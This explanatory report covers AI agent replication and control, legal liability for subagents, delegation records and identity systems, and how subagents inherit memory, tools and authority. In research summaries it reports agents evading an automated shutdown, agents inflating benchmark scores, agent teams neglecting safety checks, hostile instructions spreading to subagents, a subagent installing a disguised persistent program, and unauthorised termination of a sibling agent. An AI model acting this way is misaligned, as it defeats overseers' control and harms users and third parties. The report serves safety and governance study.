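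Changing the rules can also cause growth. In a system with two pools of agents, suppose rule A lets only agents in pool 2 reproduce, and each places two successors in pool 1. Rule B does the reverse. Under either rule alone, the population disappears within two generations, because the successors land in a pool where they cannot reproduce. But if an operator switches rules every generation, the successors always land in the pool that can reproduce next. A population that starts in pool 2 under rule A then doubles each generation, and after 40 generations it is about a trillion times its original size. Testing each rule separately would not reveal this growth. In a similar but less extreme example, Cadotte proves that the population eventually dies out if each rule stays in force for at least two generations.

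Cadotte also offers a way to set a limit on expected harm in advance, by multiplying the expected number of opportunities to reproduce by the chance that each leads to an escape and by the harm an escape would add. For example, suppose a service starts with 100 agents, each agent makes one attempt to create a successor, and at most three-quarters of attempts produce an authorised successor. The agents and their successors will make at most 400 attempts on average before the population dies out. If no more than 5% of attempts lead to an escape, and escaped agents are quarantined before they can reproduce, the expected number of escapes is at most 20. Adding even one new agent from outside per generation removes the overall limit, because the attempts then never end.

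Cadotte draws its biology from multicellular bodies, which restrict which cells may divide and pass on their genes, and from cancer, in which cells escape those restrictions. The paper does not build on gene drive research.

### Do populations of agents evolve?

Copies that multiply evolve in the Darwinian sense only if they differ in ways that their descendants inherit and that affect how many descendants each one leaves. Cadotte shows how this could undermine a safety limit. Of ten agents, nine each have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy and one has a 51% chance, so the average is 6%. The risky agent and its descendants each leave two successors, and the others leave one. After two generations the average risk is 16.4%, above the example's limit of 11%, although neither type of agent has changed its behaviour.

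Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will put AI systems under this kind of selection, which will favour selfish ones. Companies and armed forces adopt the systems that do best against their rivals and abandon the rest. Over time, the remaining systems would be those good at spreading, whatever their developers wanted.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to domestication. People choose which systems to copy, much as breeders chose docile dogs, and can look ahead when choosing. This selection might favour obedience, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

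Later work mostly places AI systems between these positions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), as Cadotte summarises them, consider a range from breeding under human control to evolution that proceeds on its own. Paul Rainey (2023) considers ways to link the reproductive prospects of humans and AI systems so that neither does well at the other's expense. Cadotte asks what would count as evidence. In Anthropic's replication experiments, successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes and other saved state, and performance improved over the generations. These results show inheritance and change, but not that the inherited differences determined which lines left more descendants.

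The domestication argument seems right for subagents inside a harness. Developers decide which models and instructions survive, and a subagent that ends with its task leaves no descendants. But developers select for what they measure, which may not be what they want. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code, a benchmark score helped determine which agents became parents, and some agents learned to inflate their scores.

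Replicas on captured machines are much closer to the feral case, because no developer chooses which of them continue. They still need inherited variation to evolve, and exact copies of the weights, harness and prompt provide none. If replicas began to edit their own instructions, the controls would cause some of the selection. Removing the replicas that are easiest to detect would leave the others to multiply, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The dispute therefore matters most for how long a control will keep working. Whether the population grows depends on $R$, with or without evolution.

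### Where the comparison with gene drives fails

A gene drive spreads through mating, so it can pass only from parent to offspring, normally within one species, and it slows down as fewer ordinary chromosomes are left to convert. An AI replica can move to any machine that it can break into and that can run it. Its need for computing power, and often credentials, helps defenders, who can switch off a server or cancel a credential but have no similar way to stop wild mosquitoes from mating.

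Resistance also arises differently. When a gene drive's cut goes wrong, the cell's repair can make that chromosome immune, and the offspring inherit the immunity. When an agent's break-in fails, the flaw it tried to exploit remains until somebody notices and fixes it. But one software update can protect thousands of machines in a day, while a resistant chromosome has to spread over generations.

Agents can also replicate much faster than mosquitoes. Malaria mosquitoes take weeks to produce a new generation, so the ten generations in the table would take months. At the pace of Palisade's chain, ten generations of replicas would take about nine hours. An agent that only needs to start another process on the same machine, without moving any weights, can do it within minutes. Biologists monitoring a gene drive have time between generations to take samples, discuss the results and plan a response,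 but people monitoring agents may have to set automatic limits beforehand.

A gene drive changes through random mutation, and most random changes to a working mechanism damage it. An agent can change its harness or instructions on purpose, test the result and pass the improved version to its copies. A daisy-chain drive runs down because the organisms cannot rebuild the missing element, but an agent might write a replacement, so a safeguard that relies on the loss of a part may not stop it.

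Unlike drives, agents can also reason about the controls on them and look for a way around, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' tests when an automated process was shutting down their service. This makes $p$ less dependable than a drive's conversion rate, because a success rate measured against one defence may rise once the agents learn how that defence works.

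## Who is answerable for what a subagent does?

Suppose a user asks one company's AI assistant to find the best price for a rare camera lens. The assistant hires a research agent from another company. The research agent launches a scraper, a subagent that copies material from web pages, and tells it to collect every price it can find. The scraper sends so many requests to a small shop's website that the site goes down for two days and loses part of its database.

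The shop's owner wants to know who authorised the scraper, who could have stopped it and who will pay. These may be different parties. The user asked only for a price and has never heard of the shop. Software issued the order to launch the scraper. The research company could have switched the scraper off, but may not have known anything was wrong.

### When the subagent is a person

If people had done all this work, the law would have a fairly clear answer. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises US courts' rules on such relationships in its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 3.15, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the principal, and the appointing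 agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The agent also generally needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes. The authority is actual if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the appointment. It is apparent if an outsider reasonably believes this, also based on what the principal has said or done.

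Section 3.15 protects the principal, so it doesn't help the shop's owner, who is an outsider. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal, and the original agent is not responsible to outsiders for what the subagent does. A human assistant who had lawfully delegated the work could therefore tell the owner to seek a remedy from someone else.

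The owner could sue the human scraper or seek damages from someone with more money. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out three grounds for the second option. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer pays for an employee. Negligent hiring means choosing an agent who was likely to cause harm and giving them the chance to cause it. Negligent supervision means failing to train or oversee the agent. If the human scraper was the research company's employee and overloaded the site while collecting prices for it, the company would probably have to pay, because the harm happened in the course of assigned work.

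These rules exist because principals profit from what their agents do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that outsiders could not trust agents if principals could keep the gains and refuse liability for the harm.

### Where the chain breaks

The American rules all assume that agents are people or organisations. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and a subagent must also be a person. An AI assistant is not a legal person and cannot give legal consent, own money or be a defendant, so when it launches a subagent, nobody bears the duty that section 3.15 places on the appointing agent.

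The same problem affects an outsider who doesn't know who the principal is. Ordinary agency law lets that outsider treat the agent as the principal and sue the agent for an unpaid bill, but an outsider who knows only that an unidentified scraper placed the order has nobody to sue.

*Governing AI Agents* uses section 3.15 as a guide for AI subagents anyway, but it leaves some hard questions open. One is when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent. Another is what the subagent should do if the launching agent's interests conflict with those of the human principal, who may know far less about the subagent than that agent does.

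In the lens example, companies stand behind the agents, so contracts can fill part of the gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that liability follow the chain of contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's work causes A a loss, then A claims from B, and B claims from C. B cannot avoid liability by blaming C. The assistant's company would therefore claim from the research company, which would have nobody to claim from because the scraper is its own software. The shop's owner has no contract with any of them and would have to rely on negligence law or a statute.

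Long chains are a further difficulty, because a user cannot reasonably be expected to check an agent several launches away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The launch of the scraper would be a sensible place for one. But software cannot pay damages, so a firebreak only works if a company or person has agreed in advance to take on the liability the agent accepts.

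### User, deployer or developer?

The user chose the task and benefits from the result, which is a reason to hold the user liable. But the user could not see the scraper and had no say in how it worked. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for harm by machines that nobody fully controls. The user and the developer can each claim that they could not predict what the agent would do, and the agent has no guilty mind in law. A chain of agents widens the gap because so many parties contribute to the result. For crimes by AI agents, Krook would hold users liable without proof of fault where the risk was common knowledge, and would reserve offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

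The gap is narrower for someone who wants compensation rather than a conviction, because unpredictable behaviour may be a good defence to a charge that requires intent but a poor one to a claim of negligence. Blycha and colleagues argue from cases in several common-law countries that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk that its deployer accepts. Scrapers that overload websites are a familiar problem, so the research company could hardly defend itself by saying that it did not foresee this scraper bringing down this shop's site.

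The organisation that deploys an agent usually has the most control, since it chooses the agent's tools, sets its limits and can read its logs. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, a legal person, so the case fits the traditional rules of agency. Neither case involved an agent that another agent had launched.

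The lens example has two deployers, the research company and the assistant's company. The research company directly controlled the scraper. The owner would have a weaker claim against the assistant's company, but if that company chose a research service known for careless scraping, the claim would resemble one for negligent hiring. If the user had run the whole system at home with free software, they would also be the deployer and have much less of an excuse.

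The developer of the underlying model is further from the damage, but one flaw in a model can affect every company that uses it. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after it goes on the market. An American case may soon test how far a developer's duties go. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. Because OpenAI was testing its own models, a ruling might do little to clarify the duties of a developer whose model another company deploys.

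Lawmakers could also make deployers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for everything their agents launch. The shop's owner would then not need to prove carelessness inside a system that only the research company can inspect. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question and warn that companies may avoid using agents if they have no practical way to trace, limit and insure the risk. That is a fair objection to unlimited liability, but without strict liability the shop may well bear the loss instead. The research company seems the best party to pay first, with a right to claim against others whose faults contributed.

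A company also has less control over a chain of agents when other organisations run some of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. If one company ran the assistant, the research agent and the scraper, it could stop all three. In the example, however, the assistant's company can cancel its order but needs the research company to switch off the scraper, and the shop can only block the traffic.

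### What a delegation record must hold

To make a claim, the owner has to trace the damage back to a person or company. A delegation record for the example might look like this:

| Agent | Parent | Task | Permission granted | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A1 | none; the user gave the instruction | Find the best price for a lens | Search the web and spend up to $5 on research | The assistant's company |
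| Research agent R7 | A1 | Compare prices at 50 shops | Read public pages and launch subagents | The research company |
| Scraper S31 | R7 | Collect prices from one shop | Read product pages, at most one request per second | The research company |

The owner's lawyer would start with S31, find R7 as its parent and trace R7 to the research company. The permission column shows that S31 was allowed one request per second. It sent far more, so either the harness failed to enforce the limit or something bypassed it. If the record contained no limit, suspicion would fall on whoever designed the grant. The record at least has to show what permissions a child had, though keeping them within its parent's is a separate problem.

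The record needs dates and times too. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and apparent authority can last longer, until outsiders no longer have good reason to believe the agent still has authority. If the user cancelled the job at noon and the scraper brought down the site at one o'clock, the record needs to show whether and when the cancellation reached the scraper.

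A complete record also doesn't help the owner unless something connects it to the damage, so the shop's server must hold evidence that the requests came from S31. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let outsiders check automatically whether an agent has authority, who gave it and on what conditions. A website could then refuse agents without such a credential, or keep the credential as evidence.

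Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed reports for work hidden further down the chain. The research agent would check the scraper's work and send the assistant a signed report on it with the results. The assistant would then check how well the research agent had done its checking. The assistant would not have to monitor agents it cannot see, but the research company has an obvious reason to leave an embarrassing scraper out of the report. Tomašev and colleagues would have a trusted third party certify the company's monitoring, which helps only if the certifier can detect omissions.

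### Registers and identity systems

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry links every AI system to at least one identified legal person. The scraper would need a responsible person too, even though another agent launched it. Before an agent acted, software would check the act against machine-readable legal terms, such as a contract or the relevant legislation. This proposal addresses the legal question most directly, because the registry identifies who is answerable. Its weakness is that some agents will never be registered, including replicas on hijacked machines. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should deal only with registered agents, which would give honest operators a reason to register and keep some unregistered agents out, but this policy would not have protected a shop whose public pages accept any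 visitor.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the idea that an agent should bear responsibility itself. Its system stores the owner's biometric data with the agent, so that only the owner can activate the agent, and records the link between them on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. The agent then produces a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, which would reveal whether someone had secretly replaced the program. The system seems less suited to the scraper, because another agent launches the scraper and there may be no owner present for a biometric check. A language model can also behave very differently depending on the text it reads, so proof of which program ran doesn't show that it behaved properly.

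China has built a national system for linking AI agents to verified people. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it before its public launch, which its operators had scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. A person verifies their identity once with a Ministry of Public Security service and can then link any number of agents to that identity. Each linked agent has its own cryptographic key and can prove to an online service that it belongs to a verified person, without revealing who that is. The online service keeps the proof as evidence.

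Subagents are the weak point because a subagent that uses its parent's connection to the identity system inherits the parent's link and key, so its proofs look exactly like the parent's. If the scraper did this, the record could lead to the right person but could not show whether the scraper or the research agent had sent the requests. That might make little difference to the owner's claim for compensation, but it would matter to an engineer looking for the fault, or to an operator who wanted to cut off only the scraper. Giving each subagent its own key would solve this, but it would mean registering many agents that run for only a few minutes.

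The real person named as responsible for an agent can also be the wrong one. Someone who wants to cause harm could pay or coerce another person to verify their own identity and link the agents to it. He et al. expect a market for such stand-ins to develop, as it has with other real-name systems. Because a person verifies only once, one stand-in could cover many agents.

### The privacy objection

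If every agent carries its owner's name, every website it visits can learn who sent it. A person's agents might look up an illness, a divorce lawyer and a new job. Platforms could combine these visits into a profile and use it against the person. A small business's agents might reveal its plans to competitors. This is a strong objection to public registers of who owns which agent.

He and colleagues reply that a system can link an agent to a person without revealing the person to the companies the agent deals with. In the Chinese system, the Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agents they have linked. The State Information Center knows which agents share an owner but not the owner's name. To identify the owner, a legal authority must compel both bodies to disclose what they hold, and then combine the two sets of records.

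This answers the worry about companies well but the worry about the state only weakly, because both bodies belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that the restraint is legal rather than technical, that nobody notifies the person identified, and that no single overseer can check a whole trace from agent to person. They also accept that cryptography could protect better against abuse by requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone could learn the name. Their account deserves some caution because they come from the organisations that built and run the system, and the lead author has a financial interest in it.

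The system is voluntary under current law, which is an important part of He and colleagues' case for it. Chinese policy on agent identity may be moving towards compulsion. In June 2026, China's standards authority released seven guidance documents on connecting agents, and it plans to make those on identity codes mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). Requiring a code for each agent would make it harder to stay outside the system, though it is not the same as requiring a link to a person.

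Because the user's identity is kept private, the shop owner cannot look up who sent the scraper and has to persuade an authority to trace it. That may be reasonable after serious damage, but the owner would probably give up over a loss of a few hundred dollars.

### Why a record is not responsibility

A record can show who received each task even when nobody took care of the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this happens by giving the same job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same model. The study tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

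In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which brought the average cost to $1,445.

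Teams tended to choose the cheaper and more dangerous side. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that traded views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore little assurance of how a team will behave.

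Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole and to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they discovered the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

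This is good but not conclusive evidence that neglected checking explains much of the gap on that task. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, neglected checking consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work or report concerns to the manager. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it, helped more. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 26 points over an ordinary team, though the effect varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification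 from the manager, and raised the score by 32 points. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. The study covered only Claude models, so the remedy may work less well for others.

Each coder had a clear assignment, and the transcripts recorded what each one did. A delegation record would have shown who made each part of the program, but no one was assigned to check the whole. The same could happen in the lens example. The research agent's job was to compare prices and the scraper's was to collect them, so no agent was responsible for keeping the shop's website running. An agent with that responsibility, and the power to slow or stop the scraper, might have prevented the damage.

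Such an agent still could not pay for any damage it failed to prevent, so the research company would remain answerable. The company could also make the opposite mistake and name a person who has no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human is part of the chain mainly to absorb the blame. If the company's register named one junior employee as responsible for ten thousand scrapers, the shop's owner would have a name, but the employee could neither watch the scrapers nor pay for the damage. The person named should be able to stop the agent, and the company should have the money or insurance to pay for damage that person fails to prevent.

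## What do subagents inherit, and how does it go wrong?

A new subagent starts with what its harness gives it, which is usually a task, some of its parent agent's text, a set of tools and the credentials to use them. If the text is wrong or the tools are too powerful, the subagent can do damage while following its instructions correctly. Cai and colleagues set out rules for what should pass from parent to subagent, then showed how to break each rule in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

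### Three rules for a family of agents

In their model, agents form a tree with the main agent at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, which determines the tools, files and outside services it may use. It also has capabilities, such as launching a child, stopping one or talking to the user. A child may exist for a single task or indefinitely.

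An agent's memory includes its conversation so far, saved notes and retrieved documents. A child can inherit all of its parent's memory, part of it or none. If $M(a)$ is the parent's memory, $M(b)$ the child's, and $S$ the part of $M(a)$ that the parent selects, the memory rule is

$$M(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} M(a) & \text{full inheritance} \\ S & \text{partial inheritance} \\ \emptyset & \text{no inheritance.} \end{cases}$$

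The resource rule limits a child to what its role needs. If $r$ is the child's role and $T(r)$ the set of resources for that role, then

$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq T(r).$$

Under the termination rule described earlier, only an agent's parent or the main agent may stop it, and only with the capability to do so. The paper's text also lets an agent stop its grandchildren, but its formula does not. This discrepancy matters to anyone trying to stop an agent and all its descendants.

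Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw version 3.13 with close to default settings, except that they switched on command-line access.

### Memory the child did not need

The researchers told the main agent to open a file whenever a user typed "popcorn". They then had it launch a subagent to tell jokes about history, and told the subagent nothing about the file. When they typed "popcorn" to the subagent, it opened the file and reported the contents. That instruction was harmless, but a hostile one that the main agent had picked up from an email could pass to a subagent in the same way.

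Cai and colleagues write that an OpenClaw child receives its parent's complete state. According to OpenClaw's current *Sub-agent tool reference*, a child attached to a chat thread copies the parent's conversation by default, but other children start without it unless the parent requests a copy. The joke-telling subagent was a chat session, so the demonstration is sound, but the claim is too broad for OpenClaw as it now works.

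Hermes and another open-source system, Agent Zero, start each child from a written brief, so a bad instruction reaches the child only if the parent includes it in the brief. Cai and colleagues attribute this mostly to the two systems having fewer features, and warn that each new feature could bring the problem back.

### Tools the job does not call for

In the version of OpenClaw that Cai and colleagues tested, subagents received every tool except those for managing sessions. At the researchers' request, a subagent launched for an unrelated task ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw neither blocked these steps nor asked the user to confirm them.

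Commercial coding agents have a similar weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI under three permission settings each. In all 45 runs, a child could write files outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could, whatever the child's job. Each combination of agent and setting had only five runs, so rare exceptions are possible.

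OpenClaw now removes some tools from every subagent, including those for scheduling work and sending messages, according to its *Sub-agent tool policy*. It does not remove the command line. The compulsory removals are the same for every role, so a subagent that tells jokes loses the same tools as one that writes software. Operators can restrict the remaining tools themselves, so the resource rule holds only where someone has written a suitable list.

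A child can also inherit too few restrictions. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes OpenClaw children that did not inherit their parent's limits on nesting depth, number of children and control over other agents. A restricted subagent could therefore launch a less restricted one. Version 2026.4.22 fixed the flaw. A harness should always pass a parent's restrictions on to a child, but only the permissions the child needs for its job.

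### Information that goes out of date

Suppose a user asks an agent to email every customer, and the agent launches a child to do it. A minute later the user tells the agent to leave out anyone who has unsubscribed. The child has only the original instruction and emails everyone. Similarly, if someone deletes a hostile instruction from the parent's memory, a child launched earlier still has its copy, which can undo the fix. Cai and colleagues treat this as a violation of the memory rule that arises over time, because the child's memory now contains something its parent's does not.

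In the demonstration, the main agent checked a shared file that contained the word "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the word to "COMPROMISED", but the main agent's record still listed the file as verified. Two ordinary programs can fail in the same way if one changes a file after the other has checked it but before the other takes its next step. The demonstration did not test whether a subagent would act on an instruction that the main agent had withdrawn.

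Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, came closer to testing that. They asked small Qwen models questions such as which spending category had the highest total. The models always received the full list of payments, so they could work out the answer themselves. In some runs they also received the parent's current conclusion, an outdated conclusion that later payments had overturned, or both. The table shows how many percentage points these notes added to accuracy, compared with the list alone:

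| Model size (parameters) | Current conclusion | Current conclusion and 32 copies of the outdated one | 32 copies of the outdated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +29 | 0 | −33 |
| 1.7 billion | +31 | −19 | −64 |
| 4 billion | +18 | +15 | −75 |
| 8 billion | +15 | +13 | −78 |

The two larger models mostly ignored the outdated conclusion when they also had the current one. With only the outdated conclusion, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, although it still had enough information to work out the correct answer. A subagent launched before a correction also has only the outdated conclusion, so a more capable subagent is not necessarily safer.

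These models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and repeating one mistake 32 times is an extreme test. But when parent models wrote the notes themselves, a single outdated copy made the 1.7-billion-parameter model do worse than it did with the list alone. On two published sets of reading questions, no model did significantly worse when given both conclusions than when given neither.

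### Stopping an agent without the right to

Cai and colleagues had the main agent launch two subagents, one to report the Bitcoin price and one to track it. The researchers told the reporter to stop the tracker, and it did, although it had not launched the tracker. An owner would probably notice that price updates had stopped, but the loss of an agent that checks the others' work might be harder to spot.

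OpenClaw's developers had already found a related flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), a sandboxed subagent with few permissions could stop a sibling, or redirect it to use the sibling's broader tools. Version 2026.3.11 limited each subagent's control to its own descendants. If the "3.13" that Cai and colleagues tested is version 2026.3.13, their reporter agent stopped its sibling after that fix. They attribute this to the agent's reasoning, not to a dedicated stop command. But a model can end a program only through some tool, and the agent may have used the command line that the researchers had switched on, which a check on the stop command alone would not cover.

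People and outside programs can also wrongly stop agents. OSV's *GHSA-5hff-46vh-rxmw* describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a caller with read-only rights terminate a running subagent. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.2.

An agent can also fail to stop a task that it has permission to stop. In all five of Li and colleagues' runs with Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and removed a background task from the list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool.

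### Why one fault reaches every child

If every launch copies the parent's whole memory, a hostile instruction in the main agent's memory reaches all its descendants. In the family of 156 described earlier, one email containing such an instruction would affect the other 155 agents with no further attack. The other failures make this worse. Unnecessary tools give each child more ways to act on the instruction, and deleting it from the parent does not remove it from children already running. A child could also stop the sibling assigned to detect the instruction.

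A fault in an agent's memory can pass from child to parent as well as from parent to child. If a child's summary repeats a hostile instruction, the parent may pass that instruction to the next child it launches.

The harness copies inherited memory as text during an ordinary launch, without the weight transfer and break-in that a replica involves. But a fault in that text is easier to remove than a replica, because it lasts only as long as the conversations, notes and files that contain it.

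Replacing the model may not help either. Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI and reproduced the failures with all five, although they give no success rates. They conclude that the harness is at fault, which is convincing for memory and tools because the harness controls what a subagent receives. The conclusion is less convincing for termination, because a model could refuse to stop a sibling agent.

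### Three proposed defences

Cai and colleagues match their defences to the failures as follows:

| Failure | Proposed defence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Memory limited by role | At launch |
| Missing resource control | Capability registry | At every tool call |
| Outdated information | Shared revision log | Before the child acts on a remembered item |
| Wrongful termination | Capability registry | At every attempt to stop an agent |

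The capability registry has an entry for each child that lists what it may do. The parent fills in the entry at launch according to the child's role, but cannot grant anything it lacks. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a separate program checks every tool call against it. Under this scheme, the subagent in the demonstration would have had no command line to run the disguised program. If an agent tries to stop a sibling, the harness holds the request until their parent approves it.

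The registry doesn't protect a child from a compromised parent, which can assign it a powerful role. It only keeps the child within the parent's own permissions, and a main agent often has very broad ones. Because the registry entry is fixed, a child that discovers halfway through a job that it needs another tool must also give up or hand the job back.

To limit memory by role, the harness would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each by sensitivity. A child would receive only the segments that its role allows, so the joke-telling subagent would never see the "popcorn" rule. The scheme depends on accurate labeling, which Cai and colleagues leave for future work. Sensitivity is also a poor guide to whether a text is hostile. A poisoned public web page might get the lowest label and so reach every child.

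The revision log is a shared record of changes to memory, to which entries can be added but never removed. A child that received an item at time $t_0$ checks the log before using the item, and treats it as invalid if the log shows a withdrawal after $t_0$. As written, the formula covers only withdrawals, so it would miss a subagent's update to the "SAFE" file, although the paper's worked example counts updates too. The child's model might still mishandle a warning, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the harness rejects actions based on outdated information. Even this version would not catch a conclusion that the child had already drawn from the withdrawn item and saved in its notes.

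Cai and colleagues did not build or test any of these defences. They state without proof a theorem that no child can exceed its registered permissions, and it holds only if every action passes through the registry. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes enforcing a similar boundary in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent could share memory or hand over work only along links that developers had set up when building the system, and the kernel would stop a program that tried to write anywhere else. This boundary is harder to get around, but it makes it hard for an agent to launch a child that nobody planned for.

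### What narrower inheritance costs

A control that blocks attacks may also block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. No such figures exist for the defences that Cai and colleagues propose, but related experiments give some idea of the drawbacks.

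To fill in the registry, someone has to work out what each child needs, and current models do this badly. In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) had twelve models manage subagents in 41 workplace scenarios and measured what share of the files each parent made available were opened by its children. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%. This is a harsh measure, because a parent cannot always know in advance which file holds the answer. Still, it suggests that a registry filled in by today's models would often grant more access than necessary.

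Training can teach a model to grant its subagents less access without completing fewer tasks. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained models on examples built from written procedures that list the tools and files for each step. After training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's subagents opened 60% of the files available to them, up from 35% and higher than for any of the twelve models. The share of tasks completed rose from 45% to 57%, but this is not evidence that narrower access improves results, because the training also taught the model how to do the tasks.

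Limiting memory causes problems because agents need some of what the others know. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of factual web searches, found that splitting the work among subagents did not consistently give more accurate answers than using a single agent. One reason was that a parent might never learn that its child's search had failed. Telling children to report failures helped only a little, and giving the parent their complete records would have filled its context again.

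Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that a well-chosen selection can work better than either extreme. Averaged over their four main models, accuracy was 95% when the child received only the current conclusion with the list, 74% when it also received the 32 outdated copies, and 72% with the list alone. The researchers knew which conclusion was correct, so a real parent would probably choose less well. For the two larger models, leaving out the outdated copies added only two or three points, so for developers of stronger agents, keeping hostile instructions from reaching a child is a better reason than accuracy to limit what it inherits.

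## How can authority be shared among subagents without being multiplied?

A rule that no child may hold more authority than its parent does not limit what several children can do together. Zhu and Wang (2026) show this with an example in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. An agent that may spend up to 100 units of money produces two successors, and each receives a copy of its grant. Each successor passes a check against the parent's limit, but together they can spend 200.

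In their second case, which involves no numbers, one successor is allowed to read secret files but not to send anything out, while the other is allowed to send data to outside addresses but not to read secrets. Neither can leak a secret alone, but together they can if the first passes what it has read to the second.

Zhu and Wang write mainly about agents that rewrite their own code, so the successors in their example are new versions of the same agent. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary subagents that receive copies of their parent's permissions.

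### Why scope narrowing is not enough

Scope narrowing is the rule that a child may receive only part of its parent's permissions, never more. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact version. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use ($R$), the types of action it may take ($A$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$) and the combinations of actions it must avoid ($X$). If the subscript $p$ marks the parent's scope and $r$ marks what the child's role allows, the child's own scope is

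$$R = R_p \cap R_r, \quad A = A_p \cap A_r, \quad D = D_p \cap D_r, \quad X = X_p \cup X_r.$$

A child agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its own scope and its parent's, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. Software outside the model computes these limits, so neither agent can loosen them.

This rule protects against a compromised subagent, which can reach no more than its parent could. But it limits each child's grant only by its parent's, regardless of what its siblings hold. In the family of 156 agents described earlier, every member could hold a 100-unit grant, for a total of 15,600 units.

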